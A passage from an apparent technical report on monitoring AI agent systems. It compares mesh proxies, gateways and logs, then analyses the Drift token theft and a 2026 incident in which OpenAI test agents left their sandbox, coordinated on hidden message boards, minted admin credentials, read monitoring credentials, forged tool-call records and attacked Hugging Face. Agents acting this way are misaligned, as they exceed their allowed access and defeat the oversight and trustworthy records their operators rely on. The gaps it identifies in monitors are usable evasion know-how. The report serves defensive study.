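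*Meshlib* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) gives an example of lateral movement that depends on this difference. A login service needs to look up accounts in a user management service. An attacker who controls the login service uses the same connection to create a new account for later use. Both requests go to the same port, so a Layer 4 rule must allow both or neither. A Layer 7 rule can allow the path for looking up accounts and refuse the one for creating them.

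### Shared proxies in place of sidecars

Istio also has an "ambient" mode, which works without sidecars. Each machine runs one shared proxy, ztunnel, that handles encryption and Layer 4 rules for all the pods on it. Ztunnel does not parse HTTP headers, according to Istio's *Layer 4 Networking & mTLS with Ztunnel*. Layer 7 rules require a waypoint, a separate proxy that can serve many workloads.

Workloads that share a proxy keep separate identities. Ztunnel keeps a certificate for each service account on its machine, as Istio's *Ambient data plane* explains, and the certificate authority rejects requests for certificates for accounts not running there. Cilium, another mesh, applies Layer 4 rules in the kernel with eBPF programs and sends traffic through one Envoy proxy per machine when a rule requires Layer 7.

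The designs differ in what an attacker gains from a compromised agent. A sidecar runs inside the agent's own pod, and Istio advises assuming that anyone who compromises the workload also controls the sidecar. The attacker could then copy the sidecar's private key and impersonate the agent from elsewhere. Ztunnel runs outside the pod, so its keys are harder to reach from a single agent. But an attacker who takes over ztunnel gets the keys of every workload on the machine, and one who takes over a waypoint can read or alter all the traffic it serves.

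A prompt injection alone does not usually give the attacker this kind of access, but it might if the agent can run commands, as Deploy may well need to. An investigator who suspects Deploy should therefore rely more on the logs of the services it called than on the log from Deploy's own sidecar. According to Istio's documentation, a compromised workload cannot bypass the rules that other workloads' proxies enforce.

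### What a gateway adds

Agent traffic is difficult for an ordinary Layer 7 proxy to interpret. Until the July 2026 version of MCP, every operation was a POST request to the same endpoint, as Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* describes. The tool's name was inside the message, so a path-based rule could not distinguish a request to list tools from one to transfer money.

A gateway for agent traffic parses these messages. In agentgateway, an open-source example, an administrator could write this rule:

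```
jwt.sub == "office-manager" && mcp.tool.name == "lookup_customer"
```

The first part checks the person named in the signed token that comes with the request, and the second checks the tool. According to agentgateway's *MCP authorization*, the gateway also removes forbidden tools from the list it returns, so the agent's model never receives their descriptions. In a demonstration by Learn Cloud Native (2026), a test server offered many tools, but the client found only `echo` through the gateway.

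Envoy AI Gateway, also open source, can attach credentials to requests. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Gateway* shows how to forward a user's personal access token to one tool server and withhold it from the others. The gateway can also hold a server's API key and add it to each request, so that an attacker who redirects the agent cannot make it reveal the key. But the tool's own log may then show only the gateway's key, so an investigator needs the gateway's log to find out which agent made the call.

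Some rules depend on a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Envoy AI Gateway can read the arguments before allowing or refusing the call. The MCP rules in agentgateway cannot, so the recommended way to check arguments there is a separate policy on the route. Agentgateway can also pass a call to an external policy server, which can allow, change or refuse it.

Envoy itself has a filter that parses A2A messages. By default, the filter rejects any message over 8 KB, according to Envoy's *A2A (proto)*. That is roughly 1,300 words of English, so a firm whose agents send one another documents would have to raise the limit, which can go up to 10 MB.

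The July 2026 headers let a proxy read the tool's name without opening the message. Tigera, which works on such a gateway, welcomes this as a fix for an old problem. The agentgateway (2026) project argues that gateways still need to read the message, because a client could name a harmless tool in the header and a different one in the body. Its gateway compares the two and rejects a mismatch before the request reaches a tool. A proxy that reads only headers also cannot remove forbidden tools from a list, because the list is in the body of the reply. The project has an interest in this argument, but the objection is sound wherever the client might be malicious, so headers are adequate for sorting traffic but less so for enforcing rules.

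Refused calls are also useful to a monitor, because an agent following injected instructions may try a forbidden tool, then another. Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes project, proposes recording each refusal explicitly and giving an agent's retries a common trace identifier, so that the attempts appear together.

Service meshes have begun to incorporate agent gateways. Istio 1.30 added experimental support for agentgateway, at first only for gateways. Istio's *Use agentgateway* now also describes running it as a waypoint, which puts a proxy built for MCP traffic between workloads inside the mesh. The feature is off by default.

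### Latency and processor cost

Istio's *Performance and Scalability* gives resource figures for version 1.24 at 1,000 HTTP requests a second, with 1 KB of content each. A sidecar used about 0.20 of a virtual processor and 60 MB of memory, a waypoint 0.25 and 60 MB, and ztunnel 0.06 and 12 MB. A request normally passes through two sidecars, which together use about 0.4 milliseconds of processor time. In ambient mode it passes through two ztunnels, which use about 0.12 milliseconds. If the firm wants to apply rules to HTTP requests, it also needs a waypoint, which raises the total to 0.37 milliseconds and removes most of the saving.

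Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, compared four meshes on Google Cloud machines with eight virtual processors each. A load generator sent 3,200 requests a second over 1,600 connections to a simple web server that waited 200 milliseconds before each reply. Without a mesh, 99% of requests finished within 220 milliseconds. The table shows how much each mesh added to that time and to processor use when client and server were on different machines.

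| Mesh | Design | Added latency (99th percentile) | Added processor cores, client and server together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istio | Sidecars | 370 ms | 1.48 |
| Linkerd | Sidecars | 80 ms | 0.37 |
| Istio ambient | Shared proxy on each machine | 30 ms | 0.47 |
| Cilium | Shared proxy on each machine | 220 ms | 0.13 |

Istio's 1.48 cores work out to about 0.46 milliseconds of processor time per request, close to the figure from Istio's own tests. The latencies are harder to compare directly because Istio's sidecars parsed HTTP and ztunnel did not.

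Parsing was the main source of overhead. In a separate test of maximum throughput, Istio's sidecar cut the number of requests per second by 95%. Switching off encryption made little difference, but switching off HTTP parsing as well raised throughput nearly fivefold.

Mostafaei and Van Liempd found the same pattern in Cilium in 2026. Layer 7 rules roughly tripled both latency and processor use compared with Layer 4, and parsing accounted for 62–77% of the extra latency. They ran TrainTicket, a test application of dozens of small services, on one eight-core machine. Their own system, Meshlib, avoids the second round of parsing by checking the rules inside the receiving application, which has to parse the request anyway. Meshlib had lower latency than Istio, Linkerd and unmodified Cilium. But an attacker who controls the application could bypass the checks, and the library exists only for Java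 programs built with Spring Boot.

The added delay and processor use probably matter less for agents than for ordinary web services. An agent often waits seconds for its model, so a delay of tens of milliseconds on a tool call is hard to notice. At ten requests a second, two Istio sidecars would use about 0.4% of one processor core. But agents' messages can be much longer than 1 KB, and a gateway that reads arguments has to parse more than HTTP headers. The documentation pages on MCP rules for agentgateway and Envoy AI Gateway give no latency or processor figures, so a firm would have to measure the overhead with its own traffic.

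### What passes a proxy unnoticed

Inbox and Planner share a process, so the task that Inbox gives Planner doesn't pass through a sidecar. Neither do the messages between an agent and an MCP server that it starts as a local program and communicates with directly. The firm could put that server behind a gateway, but it would have to run Inbox and Planner in separate pods to expose their handover to a sidecar.

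Some network traffic also bypasses the proxy. Istio redirects all incoming TCP traffic for a pod in the mesh through the sidecar but does not guarantee this for outgoing traffic, so its documentation recommends extra steps for firms that need outbound rules. An agent manipulated only by injected text would normally still use the sidecar, but malicious code running in the agent's container could bypass it. In ambient mode, a program outside the mesh can send requests to a workload without passing through its waypoint.

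Encryption limits what the proxy can log even when traffic passes through it. When an application encrypts its own connection, the sidecar can read only the handshake, which includes the server's name, as Istio explained in a 2019 post on outgoing traffic. If Deploy sends the customer file over HTTPS, its sidecar can record the server's name, the time and the number of bytes, but not the contents. The client supplies the name, so malicious code could give a false one.

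The agents' exchanges with their models are encrypted in the same way. A firm can send them through a gateway that decrypts them and then encrypts them again before passing them on. According to agentgateway's *Observability*, the gateway then reports the model, the number of tokens and the cost. This gives the firm a record, but it also creates another place where an attacker or a curious administrator could read the exchanges.

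Data and Deploy share a service account, and Istio bases the name in a certificate on that account, so their certificates carry the same name. Their pods have different addresses, so an investigator can still tell them apart with a record of which pod held which address. But a rule based on the certificate applies to both, so Deploy can do anything the rule allows Data to do. Inbox and Planner share both an account and an address, so a gateway could distinguish them only if each presented its own token.

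The route through the shared folder is harder to follow. If Data and Deploy reach the file server over HTTP, a proxy can log the name of the file that one wrote and the other read. Many systems instead mount shared folders as if they were local disks. The host machine then usually connects to the file server from outside the pod, so the sidecar doesn't log the connection.

When another company hosts an agent, the firm depends on its agreements with that company to learn anything beyond the request and the reply. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of system, in which one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents operate in an open environment with no central authority. They find that the deploying organisation generally loses access to controls from one tier to the next. For monitoring, this would mean that the firm can install its own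 proxies in the first tier, has to negotiate for its partners' logs in the second, and may have only its own record of the exchange in the third.

The most serious limit in the example attack is that the calls are permitted, since Planner may call Data and Data may query the database. A gateway can refuse the malicious request only if it differs in form from a legitimate one. For example, a rule that every query must include a customer number would block an attempt to copy the whole table but not a request for one particular customer's record. Checking the user's identity does not help either, because the agents are working with the office manager's authority.

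Deploy's transfer at 10.00 is much easier to stop. A gateway that carries all of Deploy's outgoing traffic could block every address except the cloud provider's. An attacker who knew this might rent storage from the same provider, and the firm would then need a rule that also checks for its own cloud account.

### Comparing four vantage points

The table compares what a monitor could record about each step from four places. "Identity provider logs" are the records of the server that checks logins and issues tokens. The comparison assumes favourable settings: traces include message text and file names, the kernel monitor can read traffic between agents and their models, the sidecars parse HTTP, and Planner and Data exchange tokens. It also assumes that the agents encrypt their own connections to outside services, and that Data and Deploy mount the shared folder as a disk.

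| Step | Identity provider logs | Framework traces | Kernel probes | Sidecars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inbox reads the email | **Partly:** access to the mailbox, not the email | **Fully:** the mail tool's result | **Fully:** the connection, and the email in Inbox's prompt | **Partly:** the mail server's name, the time and size |
| 2. Inbox gives Planner a task | **Not at all:** no token changes hands | **Fully:** the handover and its text | **Partly:** the task in Planner's prompt, but not the handover in memory | **Not at all:** nothing crosses the network |
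| 3. Planner asks Data for records | **Partly:** the token exchange, not the request | **Fully:** the request and the database query | **Fully:** both connections, and the request in the model traffic | **Partly:** both connections and the size of the request |
| 4. Data writes the file | **Partly:** at most a login by the shared account | **Fully:** the tool call and file name | **Fully:** the process, the file and the write | **Not at all:** the host machine makes the connection |
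| 5. Deploy reads the file and sends it out | **Partly:** at most a login by the shared account | **Fully:** both tool calls, in a new trace | **Fully:** the read and the outside connection | **Partly:** the outside server's name, the time and size |

Framework traces and kernel records together are the smallest combination that reliably covers the whole path. The traces cover all five steps and, on favourable assumptions, could reconstruct the path alone, but they can miss what a script does, which kernel records capture. Sidecar logs provide a separate check on who called Data, because they record the caller identity that Data's own proxy verified. The identity provider's logs show whose authority the agents used.

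An investigator also needs identifiers that appear in more than one set of records:

| Link | Shared identifier |
|---|---|
| From Inbox through Planner to Data | A trace identifier that each agent passes on |
| Between a trace and the kernel's records | The pod's name and the process number |
| From Data's write to Deploy's read | The file's full path on the server, the times and, if possible, a fingerprint of its contents |
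| Between kernel records and a sidecar's log | The connection's source address and port, with the time |
| Between a token server's log and the rest | The token's own identifier, if it has one |

Gateways already have some support for trace identifiers. Google's Agent Gateway, for instance, passes them between agents and tools and includes them in its request logs, according to Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway*. The records must include the pod's name because Data and Deploy share an account. The machines' clocks must also agree closely, or the investigator could put a read before the write it depended on.

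A trace identifier normally isn't passed from Data to Deploy through the folder. The firm could have Data store the identifier with the file and have Deploy copy it into its own trace. This would make the link between the two agents easy to search for, but an attacker who ran code in Data's container could omit or replace the identifier. The kernel's record of the file would still connect the two agents.

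## What monitoring recorded in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 an attacker used credentials issued to a chat agent to copy data from other companies' systems. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, although no outsider had told them to. Investigators have published detailed accounts of both incidents, which describe what records survived and who acted on them.

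### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many customers had given it OAuth tokens to access Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. According to Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an attacker stole those tokens and used them to export data from 8 to at least 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

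The intrusion had begun months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that, according to the company, the attacker had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, between March and June. Investigators also found signs of reconnaissance in the Salesloft and Drift systems from those months. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, according to a Salesloft statement quoted by CyberScoop. At the time of CyberScoop's report, Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

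With the tokens, the attacker could send requests to Salesforce from their own machines without redirecting Drift itself, so a trace of Drift's conversations or a kernel monitor on its servers would probably have missed the exports. The useful record was Salesforce's logs, which showed when Drift's account connected and which queries it ran. The attacker deleted the query jobs, but this did not affect the logs.

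Several of the account-level signals described earlier were present. Google published 20 network addresses linked to the attack, 18 of them exits from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. It also listed four names that the attacker's software gave when connecting, and marked two as malicious. The queries were probably unusual for a chat agent. One series of queries counted all the records in four tables, and another query requested up to 10,000 support cases. But each customer could see only the activity in its own account, and Larsen and colleagues do not say who noticed the theft first.

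Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, had received no notice that it was affected, but it checked and found one exposed email account.

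Revoking Drift's tokens also did not invalidate other credentials in the data the attacker had already copied. The attacker searched that data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. If a customer had pasted a password into a support case, anyone who read the case could use it to enter another system. An identity graph built from access policies has no edge for this route. To add one, a security team would have to search its records for credentials and connect each record to the account that its credential opens.

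### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products to measure what the models could do. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

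Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

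The agents used several kinds of identity:

- OpenAI had given many of its test workloads the same credential for Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. The message board was in this store.
- Agents created administrator accounts in Artifactory. Responders later removed 22.
- Agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.
- Inside Hugging Face, agents collected credentials for its production systems, including service accounts.

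An entry in Artifactory's log could show that a test workload had connected, but not which agent it was. The service account that Data and Deploy share in the four-agent firm creates the same problem.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted through the company's security alerts, and the correlation between several of them exposed the compromise. The company later published a more critical technical timeline. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security systems had produced signals, but nobody raised their priority or connected them while the attack was running.

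The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on Saturday 11 July, and in under 13 hours they had administrative access across several clusters, or groups of servers. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. It then rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

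Investigators could reconstruct the attack in detail. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, according to a passage of the timeline quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face used language models to analyse the records in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

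A simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the traffic. A monitor that recorded every message but checked only the readable text would have stored most of these secrets without detecting them.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had noticed parts of the activity well before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | Response |
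|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | None reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, which probes machines for open services | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage in Artifactory | OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
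| 19 July | The monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related calls from roles associated with Artifactory | OpenAI stopped the test and, a day later, linked its agents to Hugging Face |

The 27 June alert was a true positive, and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing. Port sweeps may have seemed normal in a test of hacking ability, although OpenAI does not give this as its reason for letting the test continue. OpenAI says that in early July the importance of the messages between agents was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response. A more accurate detector would not have solved that problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

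The early July measures helped OpenAI only briefly. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board in the rebuilt store.

The alert on 19 July, at 12.03 UTC, concerned an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, separate from the one on Hugging Face. At 14.43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Responders began to stop the test at 17.37, about five and a half hours after the alert. That delay might be tolerable against a person working by hand, but these agents were much faster.

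OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Responders discovered the link on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same storage account at the third company. The identifiers that the two companies' records had in common were enough to establish the connection without a complete graph.

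Responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, removed the administrator accounts and shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all workloads using models from the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version.

Revoking individual credentials was not enough because agents had obtained a key that Artifactory used to sign new ones. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found the key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. In a case like this, responders have to replace the signing key and remove any copies, as well as revoke the credentials already in use.

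### What a graph of approved channels would have missed

OpenAI trains its models to communicate through an official collaboration tool. The messages on the board did not pass through it, so an interaction graph limited to that tool would have contained none of them and would have shown the 1,200 agents as unconnected nodes, as OpenAI intended. If the graph had also included package downloads, each agent would have had an edge to Artifactory, but those connections were allowed and legitimate agents needed them too.

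A permission graph could at least have shown that the agents were able to communicate. Under the earlier rule that links writers to readers of a shared resource, 1,200 agents produce 1,200 × 1,199 edges, or about 1.4 million. Those edges would have been a good reason to separate the agents' storage before the test, but they would not have shown which agents were exchanging messages.

To find the messages, a monitor would have needed to record each entry that an agent wrote to the store and each entry that another agent read. METR later reconstructed much of this from a copy of about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of them began with a prefix that the agents used for messages, and most of these were fragments of larger files. METR then matched messages with the transcripts of individual agents. From a sample of 100 messages, it estimated that its transcripts included the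 agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The reconstruction showed a structure that would not be visible in any single transcript. One agent had become a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. Nine of the 30 agents that METR chose at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Isolating it early might have slowed the group, but other coordinators had become more active by 11 July.

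BlindGuard can become unreliable once most of a group is compromised, so it would have had difficulty here. METR counted 533 agents that were active around the start of the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. A detector would have had to compare them with the tens of thousands of agents in the whole test.

Watching Artifactory alone would still have missed some communication, because the agents also shared files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. METR found that such channels carried only a small minority of the relevant communication. METR also notes that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards.

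Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, and none recorded the time of each action, so METR had to estimate it. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false tool calls, in which the recorded command or output did not match what had happened. All the cases METR found were small experiments, but they confirm that a trace is unreliable once an agent controls part of the system that produces it.

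OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors read. This could be consistent with METR's finding if OpenAI's monitors used a different record from the transcripts it gave METR, but neither organisation says so. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

METR investigated for six days on OpenAI's premises, using about $400,000 of model access that OpenAI provided for free. There was so much text that METR delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' work and expects that others remain. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own records support the broad picture, but the finer counts are estimates. The method is better suited to investigating an incident afterwards than to runtime monitoring.

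### Stolen authority and agents that exceed their task

In the Drift case, as in a prompt injection, an outsider chose the harmful goal. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, began with a legitimate task and went beyond its limits without an outsider's instructions.

The distinction became less clear once the agents found the board. They received requests and assignments from one another, and METR suggests that they may have treated some of these as instructions. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but they joined anyway. The attack therefore spread through messages, much as a prompt injection might. However, a rule that checks for untrusted text from outside the firm, like the one applied earlier to the stranger's email, would have found none. To catch the attack, it would also have had to treat messages from other agents as untrusted.

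The table compares signals in the two cases. The entries on decoys are inferences, because the published accounts do not describe any decoy credentials in place at the time.

| Signal | Drift | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| New source location | Yes, including Tor addresses | Not inside OpenAI, where the agents worked from their assigned sandboxes |
| Departure from the account's role | Yes, large exports of customer records | Yes, the port sweep and the identity-related calls |
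| Unauthorised administrator account | None reported | Yes, found on 5 July |
| Use of a decoy credential | Likely, since the attacker searched for keys | Likely, since the agents collected and tried exposed credentials |
| Stated reasoning | None to read | Yes, often explicit |

Activity outside an account's role and use of a decoy are the most widely applicable of these signals because neither depends on why someone is misusing the account. The first signal is less useful in tests like ExploitGym, because a role is harder to define for an agent whose job is to attack software. OpenAI is now adding decoys to its research systems.

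Reading an agent's reasoning helps only when the agent itself is doing the harm. OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what the monitor needed to find, which made the test easier, and it does not report how many false alarms the monitor would have raised. In the Drift case, the attacker worked outside the agent, so there was no such reasoning to read.

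In OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's disclosure, the alerts came from a port sweep, an outage, unusual account activity and correlated security signals, not from a graph of messages between agents.

### How long detection and containment took

The delays below run from the first known misuse, which may be later than the actual start.

| Activity | First known misuse | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
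| Exports with Drift's Salesforce tokens | 8 August 2025 | Tokens revoked on 20 August | 12 days |
| Mail access with Drift Email tokens | 9 August 2025 | Google confirmed the misuse on 28 August | 19 days |
| OpenAI agents' message boards | 12 May 2026 | OpenAI disabled the remaining boards on 20 July | 69 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July | 2 days |
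| The same attack, traced by OpenAI | 11 July 2026 | OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July | 9 days |

OpenAI took longer to learn of another incident than it did to learn of the attack on Hugging Face. One of its agents opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, but OpenAI did not find out until August, at least six weeks later.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a concerning result from its reasoning monitor. It expects the alerted teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this rule had applied to the port sweep on 27 June, the responders would have had to stop the test, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also building a way to halt at once all agents of a given type or on a given task.
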